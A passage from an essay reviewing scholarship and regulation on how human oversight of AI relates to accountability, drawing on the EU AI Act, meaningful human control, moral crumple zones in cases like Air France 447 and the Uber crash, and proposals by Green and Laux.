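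The amending law did not postpone the right to an explanation. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, an online copy of that provision, gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date. On paper, employers therefore had to explain their decisions to applicants 16 months before they had to appoint anyone to oversee the software. This gap suggests that the duties are separate, but it probably means little in practice. Under another amended provision, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An applicant rejected by an existing tool in autumn 2026 would therefore have trouble relying on Article 86. The exemption is narrower for public authorities, because systems intended for their use must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

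A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised for the purpose, can presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the law. EN 18286, a standard for quality management systems, deals with accountability. According to BSI, the British standards body, it helps providers define responsibilities and document their processes. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, explains that the 2025 draft turns Article 17 into a framework that outsiders can audit and makes top management responsible. An auditor using it would therefore start with the directors rather than with the person overseeing the system.

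Corrêa and colleagues reported in June 2025 that the International Organization for Standardization was developing separate guidelines on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, for every kind of organisation and every stage of a system's life. These are international guidelines, so following them would not in itself create a presumption of compliance with EU law.

### Does oversight have a purpose of its own?

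People who want to keep the duties apart can also argue from the purpose of oversight. The EU expert group placed oversight under respect for human autonomy. If a person should not be at the mercy of a machine, somebody should be able to intervene in its decisions, and an honest explanation afterwards is no substitute. The AI Act does not state this aim. Corrêa and colleagues note that the legislators wrote about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights instead, so the argument from autonomy rests more on the expert group's work than on the law.

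Corrêa and colleagues make a related argument about fairness. Human overseers might notice biased outputs and can respond with empathy to circumstances that the system does not take into account. In one of their examples, a teacher finds out that a student who keeps doing badly in exams has been looking after her siblings. The teacher can then extend her deadlines or assess her differently. Giving her a full explanation of her marks a year later would make the school more accountable, but it would be too late to help her with the exams.

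This argument works best for a human-in-the-loop. An engineer who reads a monthly report on exam results never speaks to the student and has no chance to be kind to her. The argument also shows only that accountability can't replace oversight, not that the two are unconnected. Oversight can serve autonomy or fairness and accountability as well, and Corrêa and colleagues themselves count accountability among the ways in which oversight contributes to fairness.

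Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, connect them more closely. Like Gaube and colleagues, they take the main objective of oversight to be reducing risk, and they set out four conditions for an effective overseer:

1. *Causal power*: she can actually change the system or its effects.
2. *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation, including what she could do about the risk.
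3. *Self-control*: she can choose a course of action and follow it through.
4. *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk.

A human overseer loses causal power if her stop button is broken. If her job is to watch a fleet of self-driving cars for hours while nothing happens, her mind will wander and she will lose self-control in the relevant sense. What causal power requires depends on the system. A factory robot may need a stop button, but for a tool that rates university applications, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the rating and report problems to the provider.

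The first three conditions are together sufficient for moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues equate effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If they are right, every effective overseer is morally responsible for what she does. This seems to be a problem for the view that accountability never passes to the person who clicks "approve".

The separate-duties view can still hold despite this, but only in a weaker form. Moral responsibility is not the same as accountability, but if a recruiter had the power, knowledge and time to prevent a bad rejection, it seems fair for her manager or a professional body to ask her about it. She may then have to answer for her own part, while the employer still has to answer to the applicant for the whole decision. A sensible version of the view therefore allows overseers to be accountable, and rules out only an employer using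 the recruiter's accountability to replace its own.

### Whether the compliance layer is accountability under another name

The most serious objection comes from Gaube and colleagues' own framework. Their example of compliance oversight is a hospital officer who orders a model to be retrained because of patients' reports. She receives complaints from the people affected, compares the hospital's conduct with its obligations and imposes a remedy. An auditor or ombudsman does much the same, so one could argue that the framework includes accountability in oversight under a different name.

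Whether this is right depends on what else the officer can do. Suppose several patients report that the tool missed bleeding in their scans. She reads the reports and orders the retraining, and the developers carry it out. Nobody has had to justify anything, so this is only control of the system. Now suppose she can also require the head of radiology to explain why the tool stayed in use for two months after the first complaint, and the hospital's board can discipline him if the explanation is poor. Her job title and the complaints are the same, but she is now a forum in Bovens's sense because she can demand an explanation and a poor one can have consequences, even though the board imposes them.

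The AI Office passes this test easily. It does not supervise all AI, but its remit includes many systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms. Under the 2026 amendments, it can inspect premises, examine records and order companies to explain their systems. It then sends the company its preliminary findings. It can fine the company if it decides that the company has broken the rules, and it can enforce its orders with penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. This process closely matches Bovens's sequence of explanation, questioning and judgement.

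The AI Office may begin with a weaker form of inquiry, a "simple request" for information, which a company is free to ignore, although a false answer can lead to a fine. The AI Office clearly demands an answer only when it makes the request by formal decision, and refusing can then be expensive.

During an inspection, the AI Office may also question a company's staff, so a recruiter might have to explain why she approved a score. But the fines in these provisions apply to the company. This supports the separate-duties view quite strongly, because an overseer can supply part of the explanation without taking over the organisation's accountability.

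Other parts of the same law make the two duties harder to separate. The AI Office can order a company to correct a system as well as to explain it, so a single body has powers of control and also acts as a forum. The hospital's compliance officer may do both on a smaller scale. Because Bovens accepts bad publicity as a consequence, even an officer who can only write a critical report might count as a forum if the board is likely to read it. Much ordinary compliance work is accountability by that standard, and people who hold the separate-duties view should probably acknowledge this.

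This weakens the case for separate duties less than it may seem, because it mostly concerns the accountability of staff to their own hospital. The patient whose bleed the tool missed may have sent in the report that started the process and still never receive a reply. However thorough its compliance officer is, the hospital has a separate duty to her and to any outside regulator.

A narrower definition would separate oversight from accountability more clearly by keeping oversight close to the person at the screen, where the two are easiest to distinguish. Sterz and colleagues exclude monitoring a system's performance and making engineering decisions from human oversight, even if the overseer also does them. Two of them, Baum and Langer, also worked on the 2026 framework, which includes these tasks in the systemic layer. But the narrower definition leaves out the people who could discover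 that a hiring tool scores women too low on average. An employer that relied on it alone might appoint excellent recruiters as overseers without assigning anyone to check the average scores.

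## The view that oversight is a part of accountability

Suppose a court asks an employer why its hiring tool scored women too low. The employer answers that nobody on its staff saw the average scores, and that nobody could have changed the software anyway. The recruiters couldn't have known about the problem, and the directors can explain only why they bought the tool, so it is hard to say who could fairly take the blame. People who regard oversight as a part of accountability think an organisation should never be able to end up in this position. Their argument goes roughly like this:

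1. To hold people accountable is to make them justify what they did, and perhaps face consequences for a bad answer.
2. This is fair only if they could have understood what was going on and done something about it.
3. When an AI system makes or shapes a decision, people can understand and influence it only if the organisation has arranged some form of oversight.
4. A framework that requires accountability must therefore require oversight too, and may as well put both under one heading.

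Step 2 has official support. According to the OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI*, each party should be accountable in line with its role, the context and its "ability to act". The EU's AI Act also fits the step. Sterz and colleagues match the Act's rules to their own conditions for effective oversight. On their reading, overseers have causal power because they can reverse an output or stop the system, and epistemic access because they understand the system's limits and can interpret its outputs. An employer that follows the Act therefore gives its overseers, at least on paper, what they would need to be fairly held accountable for their decisions.

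But step 2 is more plausible for punishment than for compensation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and that it would be unfair to convict somebody who lacked them. Strict liability, under which a party can owe damages without being at fault, requires only a fairly simple kind of causal control. A court could in principle order the employer to compensate the women even if it found no employee who could have noticed the problem.

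A weaker version of step 2 survives this. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that a person who puts an AI agent to work must answer for what it does even if she is not at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Similarly, the employer could have refused to buy a tool whose average scores it could not check. It had some influence, which it used badly and long before any woman applied. But if this kind of influence is enough, step 3 looks doubtful, because choosing what to buy is very different from watching a system at work.

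### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the best-known account of the control a person needs to be responsible for a machine's behaviour. They call it meaningful human control, a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza to decisions that people make through machines. The theory holds that people are responsible for an action if the mechanism by which they decided on it responds to reasons and is their own. Somebody under the influence of a strong drug may fail the first test, and somebody who has been brainwashed fails the second. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin passes the second test, because she knew the coin was random and chose to rely on it, so she can't blame the coin. An employer that adopts a hiring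 tool has likewise made the tool part of how it decides.

Their first condition is *tracking*, which means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and would behave differently if those reasons were different. It must also track facts. A weapon, for example, must detect whether children are present at a target and act differently if they are. A probabilistic system can meet this condition if it responds reliably enough for its purpose.

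Suppose an employer decides that career breaks for childcare should not count against applicants. If the tool keeps marking these applicants down because past managers did, and the recruiters approve its scores, the employer's hiring does not track that reason, even though the recruiters could have changed the scores. According to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, classic engineering theories focus on the causal link between a controller and a machine, whereas this account focuses mainly on whether the machine's behaviour varies with the controller's reasons and goals.

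A system can track some reasons and miss others. Baum and colleagues describe a self-driving car that brakes for every pedestrian and merges perfectly, but does not follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A hiring tool might follow an instruction to reject applicants without a driving licence but undermine the employer's broader commitment to treating people fairly. A recruiter who looks at one application at a time will probably notice a breach of the licence rule more easily than unfair treatment.

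The second condition is *tracing*. According to *Meaningful human control* (2021), one must be able to trace what the system does, and what it could do, to at least one person who helped design it or works with it and who has "a proper moral and technical understanding" of it. Baum and colleagues add that this person must be in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility. At the employer, this might be a head of recruitment who knows that the tool learned from past hiring, understands what this could do to women's scores, and accepts that people may blame her for using it.

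Together, the two conditions are the best philosophical reason for connecting oversight to accountability. Tracking gives oversight a purpose, since overseers can step in when a system departs from the reasons it should follow. Tracing requires that somebody can fairly answer for the system. But neither condition includes a forum in Bovens's sense, so tracing establishes only that somebody is fit to give an account, not that they must give one. The head of recruitment, for example, could understand the tool perfectly and accept responsibility for it without ever having to reply to an applicant.

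It also doesn't follow that oversight is a *part* of accountability, even if accountability requires it. A fair exam requires that students have been taught the subject, but the teaching is not part of the exam, and a school inspector would have good reason to assess the two separately.

### Tracing without a live overseer, and the reverse

Tracing can succeed when nobody is watching the system. Suppose a bank uses software that blocks suspicious card payments in a fraction of a second. Before the launch, a fraud manager tested it on past payments and chose how suspicious a payment must be before the software blocks it. She knew that her choice would leave some honest customers unable to pay, and she signed the decision. When one of them complains, the bank can trace the blocked payment to her, and she understood the software and is fit to answer for it. This satisfies the condition, because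 the person may be somebody who designs the system rather than supervises it.

One could reply that the fraud manager did exercise oversight, only earlier, since human-in-command oversight includes deciding whether and how to use a system. This is reasonable, but it makes the view much less demanding. If every informed decision about a system counts as oversight, then the claim that accountability requires oversight means little more than that somebody must have known what they were doing. That is probably true, but an assessor could not use it to insist on a stop button or a recruiter at a screen.

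The reverse can also happen, as with a recruiter who approves 300 scores a day. She sees a number for each applicant and a button for changing it, but doesn't know what the number is based on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had such people in mind when they denied that being "in the loop" is enough for control. A person may be able to influence one part of a process but not the parts that matter more morally, or may lack the information and options to do anything useful. In the extreme case, the person's job is to push a button by reflex when a light goes on. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* adds that in automated warfare, operators may have very little time, and the way a system presents its information can bias them.

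The engineers who built the hiring tool may understand it very well but not know that this employer rejects everybody below a certain score. The recruiter knows what a rejection means to an applicant but not how the tool produces one. Together they might have all the moral and technical understanding that tracing requires, but the condition is met only if at least one person has both kinds. Unless a manager does, tracing fails, even though a human overseer approves every decision.

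A live overseer is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for tracing. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses "oversight" to mean a person watching a system while it runs. It is a smaller problem for people who also count design and purchasing decisions as oversight, but they still have to explain how an organisation can ensure that one person has the necessary understanding when two companies share the work.

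### Constantino's case for duties on both developers and deployers

In *Accountable AI*, Constantino (2025) gives a legal version of the view, treating the AI Act's binding rules on human oversight as one of its accountability mechanisms, alongside its rules on record-keeping and technical documentation. AI systems have no legal personality and can't answer for anything themselves, so accountability has to reach the people behind them. In his account, these include at least the developers who make a system and the deployers who use it. The Act doesn't define accountability, but he notes that it refers to the EU expert group's 2019 guidelines, which do.

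Constantino reads Article 14, on human oversight, together with the deployers' duties in Article 26, and concludes that developers make oversight possible and deployers carry it out. He argues that requiring a developer to build controls would be pointless if nobody had to operate them. Some scholars instead think that Article 14 binds only developers, because it requires them to design high-risk systems that people can oversee.

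He also argues from the wording of Article 14, which covers risks that arise under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Courts have mostly applied the test of foreseeability to people, to decide which risks they should have anticipated. This shows that the duty falls on humans rather than on software, which hardly anyone doubted, but it does little to settle the dispute about which humans have that duty.

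Constantino's argument about loopholes is better. Suppose a software firm sells a hiring tool that does not let recruiters see or change individual scores. The employer could plausibly say that it could not oversee the tool and so is not responsible for the lack of oversight. The firm could reply that the employer should have trained its staff to question the results. Constantino worries that such blame-shifting will leave gaps, particularly when many companies are involved. He wants both developers and deployers to make sure their staff understand AI, which the Act required when he wrote, so that a deployer's staff can question outputs even if the developer forgot to build the proper controls. He would also like the companies to hold each other accountable. He admits that the courts have yet to test his reading.

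Since Article 26 binds deployers anyway, his reading of Article 14 probably changes little when a tool has good controls. It matters more when the controls are missing, because then the employer can't use the developer's failure as an excuse. Duties on both companies still don't guarantee tracing. The developer can build an excellent screen and the employer can train its recruiters to use it, without either finding out how the tool affects women's average scores.

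Constantino's main example of missing oversight is Robodebt, an automated scheme that the Australian government introduced in 2016 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It compared people's benefits with their annual tax records and miscalculated. Anyone who could not prove the system wrong received a debt. In November 2019 the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful and ordered the government to return the money. According to Constantino, the court found that the government had relied blindly on the system, without human intervention to check its accuracy.

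Robodebt supports the view in one respect, because people checking the calculations might have stopped the false debts before anyone had to repay them. But a court still held the government to account, partly because nobody had checked. Oversight therefore seems to be something that organisations, at least, must account for, and they can't escape accountability by neglecting it.

### How six official texts arrange the two

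Official principles and guidance on AI differ on whether to join oversight and accountability. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, and the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) took its present form in May 2024. The Australian government has published two voluntary texts, *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019) and *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025). In the United States, Memorandum M-25-21, from the Office of Management and Budget, has bound most federal agencies since 2025. *Map*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is part of a voluntary playbook that accompanies NIST's framework for managing AI risks.

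| Text | Human oversight | Accountability | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, as revised in 2024 | A safeguard under the principle on human rights and democratic values | A principle of its own | Separate |
| NIST | An action: document "roles, and responsibilities for human oversight" | A question: who is accountable for ethical considerations? | Separate |
| Australian Government, 2025 guidance | Practice 6: "Maintain human control" | Practice 1: "Decide who is accountable" | Separate, but linked |
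| Australian Government, 2019 principles | "should be enabled", under the accountability principle | People responsible should be "identifiable and accountable" | Oversight nested in accountability |
| UNESCO, 2021 | A principle that begins with attributing responsibility | A principle that lists oversight among its means | Each nested in the other |
| Memorandum M-25-21, 2025 | "Human Oversight, Intervention, and Accountability" | The same heading | Merged |

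UNESCO's text is the hardest to classify. UNESCO begins its passage on human oversight by asking states to ensure that they can always attribute responsibility for an AI system to "physical persons or to existing legal entities". It then says that oversight "thus" includes public oversight as well as oversight by individuals. An employer whose tool rejected applicants without any human check could satisfy the opening sentence if the law clearly made the employer responsible. UNESCO comes closer to live control in the next paragraph, where it says that people should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. Its separate principle on accountability lists oversight, audits and impact assessments as ways of ensuring accountability.

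The OECD separated accountability and human oversight more clearly in 2024. It moved its text on traceability and risk management to the accountability principle, and put the ability to override or shut down a harmful system under safety. However, AI actors are accountable for respecting all the other principles, and one of these includes human oversight, so a company that provides no oversight has to answer for that, as with Robodebt.

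NIST suggests that organisations record who is responsible for an AI system's decisions and whether those people know the system's intended uses and limitations. This single question comes close to describing tracing, although NIST does not use the word. The agency is revising the framework and will update the playbook afterwards.

Even the American memorandum, which combines oversight and accountability in one heading, allows them to be separated in a footnote. Some safety mechanisms have to act immediately, so a person cannot practicably approve each activation, but an agency that uses one must still work out suitable oversight and accountability processes. The provision most useful to a rejected applicant is under a separate heading on appeals, which says that people affected by a decision should have access to timely human review.

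Australia moved from listing oversight under accountability to listing the two separately, but this is weak evidence that the government changed its mind about how they relate. The government was condensing ten earlier guardrails into six practices because businesses had asked for simpler guidance, and it may have chosen the headings for convenience.

### Whether a joint heading prevents a control without an owner

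People who favour a joint heading have a practical argument that doesn't depend on the philosophy. An employer can install a stop button for a recruitment tool without deciding who should press it. If the recruiters assume that the IT department will stop the tool when it goes wrong, and the IT department assumes that the recruiters will, nobody takes responsibility for stopping it. The employer could still truthfully tell an assessor using the EU list that the button exists, since the list's oversight questions don't ask the employer to name who would press it. An assessor who had to consider oversight and accountability together would be more likely to ask who should press the button and who that person answers to if they don't.

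Under the Australian principles of 2019, the organisation and individual accountable for a decision should be identifiable, and they "must consider the appropriate level of human control or oversight" for the system or use in question. So if an employer decides to let a tool reject applicants without a recruiter's involvement, someone is accountable for that decision too. Singapore's framework for AI agents also places human oversight under accountability.

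This is a good argument for connecting the two requirements, but it doesn't show that they need to share a heading. Under the first practice in Australia's 2025 guidance, an organisation documents who is accountable for each system, including for "ongoing human control and oversight", and gives these people the authority and resources they need. Where several companies are involved, it also records which of them is accountable for human oversight and intervention. This deals with part of Constantino's worry about blame-shifting. The employer with the unattended stop button would fail this practice even if its button and training satisfied the sixth practice, and an assessor could tell it what to fix.

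An assessor might miss the problem if oversight and accountability share a heading. The relevant item in the American memorandum requires oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases", but then discusses only fail-safes. An agency could write five pages about its fail-safe and one vague sentence about who is accountable for it, and a busy reviewer might well accept this. The memorandum partly remedies this elsewhere by requiring the official who accepts the risk of a high-impact use to sign the impact assessment.

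An owner is also only the actor in Bovens's account of accountability, and a rejected applicant still needs somewhere to complain. The 2025 Australian guidance covers complaints under a different practice, on understanding impacts, under which organisations should create a process for affected people to raise concerns "and receive responses".

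## The view that a human overseer takes the blame without having control

An employer that assigns responsibility for a control may choose the wrong person. Suppose it makes a recruiter accountable for its hiring tool. She approves 300 scores a day, with less than two minutes for each, and doesn't know how the tool produces them. When a newspaper finds out that the tool marks women down, the employer dismisses her and points out that a trained human approved every rejection.

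Critics of human oversight think that when it is required, organisations often give overseers the blame without the control. They agree that it is fair to blame people only for what they could have understood and influenced. In their view, oversight can damage accountability because it protects the people who chose the system from having to explain their choice.

### Air France Flight 447

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) compares such overseers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure she had limited control over, and so protects the technology's reputation.

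One of her main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. On an Airbus, the pilots' controls go through a computer. Normally the computer blocks any manoeuvre that would cause a stall, where the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the plane up. If some of its sensors fail, the computer switches to a mode called Alternate Law, which gives the pilots primary control without this protection.

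About an hour and a half into the flight, ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The plane switched to Alternate Law and sounded an alarm. One of the two junior pilots in the cockpit pulled his stick back, which raised the nose, and a synthetic voice announced a stall. He should have lowered the nose, but he kept trying to climb. The wings should have met the air at an angle of about 3 degrees, and a stall begins at 10. The angle reached 23 degrees and later 41, at which point the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Lowering the nose was still correct, but whenever a pilot did so, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. One pilot was pushing forward while the other pulled back. Only one could control the plane at a time, and the sticks didn't show either pilot what the other was doing. The plane hit the water four minutes and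 twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

The pilots had a stall warning, and Elish thinks they should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. But they did not know they were working against each other. Airbus knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this plane.

Formal authority in the cockpit rests with the pilot in command, who under American rules, for example, is directly responsible for the aircraft and has the final say over its operation. In practice, the autopilot does most of the flying, and the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring Airbus systems. The French investigators listed the sensors, the feedback from the plane's systems, the crew's responses and their training among the causes. But American news outlets put the pilots in the headlines, and CNN mentioned the known sensor problem only in the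 second half of its story.

Elish thinks that certification encourages people to blame a human overseer who lacks control. An autopilot officially works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. No certificate covers how well the pilot and the autopilot work together, so when a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially be said to have failed.

The crash is not a perfect example. The pilots did make the fatal mistake, and the official investigators did not blame them alone. Elish is writing about public perceptions rather than legal liability. In Bovens's terms, nobody held the pilots accountable, because they had died and could not explain themselves. But the crash still shows how blame can take the place of accountability, because a public that already has a culprit has less reason to demand explanations from the airline and the manufacturer.

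Elish also describes a case in which no crumple zone formed. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Because of a software error, it could deliver a dose while indicating that it had not, so the technician would give another. The press blamed the computer, and the manufacturer faced numerous lawsuits. The accidents became public only after months of inquiries had traced the fault. The technician could detect the malfunction only from patients' reports of pain, and the machine had not worked as designed. In contrast, news of the Flight 447 crash broke suddenly, the pilots could see that something was wrong, and the automation worked as designed. If these differences affect who gets blamed, a stop button makes an overseer easier to blame, even if she has no good way of knowing when to press it.

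### Green's case against oversight policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Those seven include the EU list and the 2019 guidelines behind it. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output. His criticism therefore applies to the recruiter using the tool but not to the director who decides whether to buy it.

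His first objection is that most people can't do what the policies require. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by employing somebody to approve everything. According to the research he reviews, even overseers with real discretion often accept bad outputs and override good ones. Agencies also tend to adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

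Green also objects that policymakers who trust oversight approve algorithms they should reject. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, on condition that they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. He finds this circular. There is no reason to use the score if it must not change any sentences, and if it does change them, the court's worries about errors and bias still apply.

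When such a system fails, the overseer is a convenient person to blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false match by facial recognition software. Representatives of the three companies behind the software blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed the investigation rather than the facial recognition, and said that the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to introduce the technology.

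### Making the institution justify itself first

Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which a government agency has to justify a high-stakes algorithm before using it. He does not want to ban all algorithms or leave them unsupervised.

The agency first writes a report on whether the algorithm is suitable at all. Green would rule out some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate the system is. For other uses, the answer depends on how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most of the decision-making, and too much human involvement may make the decisions worse. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the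 agency may add the algorithm only if tests show that it helps them.

If the plan relies on human overseers, the agency must also provide evidence that they can do the job. Green suggests experiments, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who would use the system, and monitoring after the launch. He would presume that oversight does not work until the agency shows otherwise.

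The agency then publishes the report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology. The council is a forum like those Bovens describes, except that it judges a plan rather than past conduct. After a failure, the agency's leaders would also find it harder to blame a caseworker for missing errors if they had promised in the report that caseworkers could catch them. Green would still hold overseers accountable, but less so where nobody could reasonably have expected them to succeed.

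Green doubts human-in-the-loop oversight, but this proposal would strengthen what the EU expert group calls human-in-command, which means deciding whether and how to use a system. The proposal is designed for governments. A supermarket buying a hiring tool, for example, has no city council to ask for approval, so the proposal would be hard to apply there.

### What the system lets the overseer do

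Whether an overseer deserves blame depends partly on how much influence the system gives her. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies arrangements by this influence, using the oracle machine from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, query an outside source (the "oracle") and continue with the answer. Here the oracle is a person, modelled as a function that gives an answer to each query. The program and this function together describe what the two compute. A query is "real" only if different answers can lead to different outputs. The person's ability to stop the program does not count, because stopping it produces no output.

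There are three main classes:

- In *trivial monitoring*, the program asks no real queries. The person can only let it finish or stop it, so any output it produces is the same whoever is watching.
- In *endpoint action*, the program asks exactly one real query and then halts, with the person's answer as the output. In computability theory, this is a many-one reduction.
- In *involved interaction*, the program asks more than one real query, with no limit fixed in advance, and uses the answers as it goes along. This is a Turing reduction.

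A driver has trivial monitoring if a route planner offers her one route, which she can take or ignore. She has endpoint action if it offers several routes and she picks one. With involved interaction, she might answer questions about when she is travelling and what she has to carry, and the planner might then suggest the train.

An overseer may have less influence in practice than on paper. In a 2023 case about credit scores from the German agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a score on which a lender relies heavily can count as a solely automated decision. The lender's employee appeared to have endpoint action, but she looked only at the score, which reduced her role to trivial monitoring.

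Chiodo and colleagues also sort failures by whether they start in the AI, the workflow, the interface, the person, or outside circumstances such as unreasonable laws. An employer can often prevent even some of the failures they attribute to the person, such as fatigue and overload.

They apply this to a crash in Arizona in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The safety driver could brake or take the wheel but could not otherwise affect the software's decisions, so they classify her role as trivial monitoring. Uber expected her to hold her hands over the wheel and her foot over the brake without touching either. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds, because nobody had programmed it to recognise jaywalkers. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly human reaction time. Uber's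 software had also disabled the car's factory-fitted safety features, which Elish says would probably have stopped it in time.

The driver bore some of the blame. She had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at her phone, and a driver watching the road might have braked even without a warning. But only she faced criminal liability, although Uber had designed both the car's software and her nearly impossible job.

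### Who should be liable

EU law requires "effective" or "meaningful" oversight in some high-stakes cases, which Chiodo and colleagues take to mean more than trivial monitoring. They would like the law to require at least endpoint action, and preferably involved interaction, because a person who takes part throughout can notice problems earlier. However, they believe that involved interaction unavoidably makes it harder to trace who or what caused a mistake. It is easy to say what a recruiter did if she made one decision at the end, but if she and the software influenced each other forty times, it may be impossible to say whose contribution caused a bad rejection.

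The three classes have exact definitions, but the argument for the trade-off is informal, and "unavoidable" is probably too strong. An oracle machine is deterministic, so an investigator with a full record of the recruiter's answers could run it again with one answer changed. But the investigator could not know how she would have answered the different questions that followed.

Chiodo and colleagues are wary of making an overseer solely liable in any of the three classes, unless she was malicious or seriously negligent. They suggest that courts could learn from British asbestos cases in which workers had developed a deadly cancer after exposure at several workplaces, and nobody could tell which employer's fibres had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure. A court might similarly divide the damages for a failed hiring tool between the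 software firm and the employer. This would be fairer than making the recruiter pay, but harder to calculate. Asbestos exposure can be counted in years, while there is no comparable measure of how much a confusing screen increased the risk of a mistake.

### A warning from the EU's data protection supervisor

Some regulators share these concerns. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight of automated decisions, warns that adding a person should not "serve as a means to deflect accountability for the system's decisions". It cites Elish on this point but offers no legal interpretation.

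Most of the paper is about mistaken assumptions, such as the belief that an overseer who is allowed to override a system is free to do so in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three categories, and the category determined how much support they received. Advisers could change the category, but they were overworked and had little training or guidance. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. In those offices, accountability made oversight worse, because the managers worried about their superiors rather than the unemployed.

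The EDPS also reports that staff on Robodebt, the Australian welfare scheme, were formally responsible for reviewing debt notices, but many approved them without a proper check because performance targets rewarded volume. Their oversight was nominal, but the case doesn't fit the critics' account of blame very well, because the government still had to answer for the scheme in court.

After a failure, the EDPS wants organisations to look for root causes instead of a culprit. If a controller misses a critical alert, the organisation should ask why the system gave one person so many alerts to handle. To make oversight work, the EDPS also recommends giving overseers enough time, showing them past failures in training, and protecting them from reprisals when they override the system. But it agrees with Green that oversight can't fix a fundamentally flawed system, and recommends public evaluation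 and approval before deployment.

### Designing for overseers who make mistakes

One reply to the critics is that most of their examples involve bad design, which is a reason to fix oversight rather than give up on it. With linked control sticks, the Air France pilots might have noticed that they were working against each other, and Uber could have left the car's own braking system switched on. Elish herself notes that automation has made flying significantly safer overall. A Polish adviser whose manager forbade overrides lacked causal power under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, so we can infer little from her failure about overseers who have it.

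Green accepts that better design could help, for example by asking for the overseer's own judgement before showing her the algorithm's, but he doubts that training can eliminate automation bias. He also argues that even perfect overseers would not make an unjust system just, and might make it harder to criticise. This is a strong argument against systems that nobody should use, but a much weaker one against putting competent recruiters in charge of a hiring tool that is otherwise worth having.

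Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, uses much the same evidence as Green but focuses on designing institutions for the expectation that overseers will fail. Democracies hold regular elections and let courts review decisions because officials may be unwise or dishonest, and they put twelve people on a jury in case some are corrupt. Laux thinks that people can reasonably trust democratic institutions partly because of this built-in distrust, and wants to build it into the oversight of AI.

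He distinguishes overseers who can change a decision as it is made, such as recruiters, from those who review it afterwards, such as auditors. Both may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. A recruiter may be bored or in a hurry, and an auditor may be lenient with a company that could hire her again.

Laux proposes six principles. Organisations should justify their use of AI and test whether their overseers can do the job. They should also rotate auditors and have several people take important decisions together. The other three, as the EDPS summarises them, are narrow mandates for the institutions involved, a right to challenge them in court, and openness about how oversight works and how well it performed in tests.

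Laux admits that these principles can conflict, because frequent rotation gives auditors less time to gain experience. He also sees a difficulty with Green's demand for evidence. Counting deaths and injuries is fairly uncontroversial, but testing whether overseers protect fundamental rights requires agreement on what a fair outcome is. Groups can also share a bias. Five recruiters who all regard a career break as a bad sign will probably confirm each other's mistakes, and the EDPS cites research suggesting that institutionalised distrust may fail where an organisation's norms are biased.

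Still, Laux has a good answer to the claim that oversight undermines accountability. An employer that followed his principles could not simply blame the recruiter, because it would have to justify relying on her and defend that choice in court.

### What the critics' view predicts

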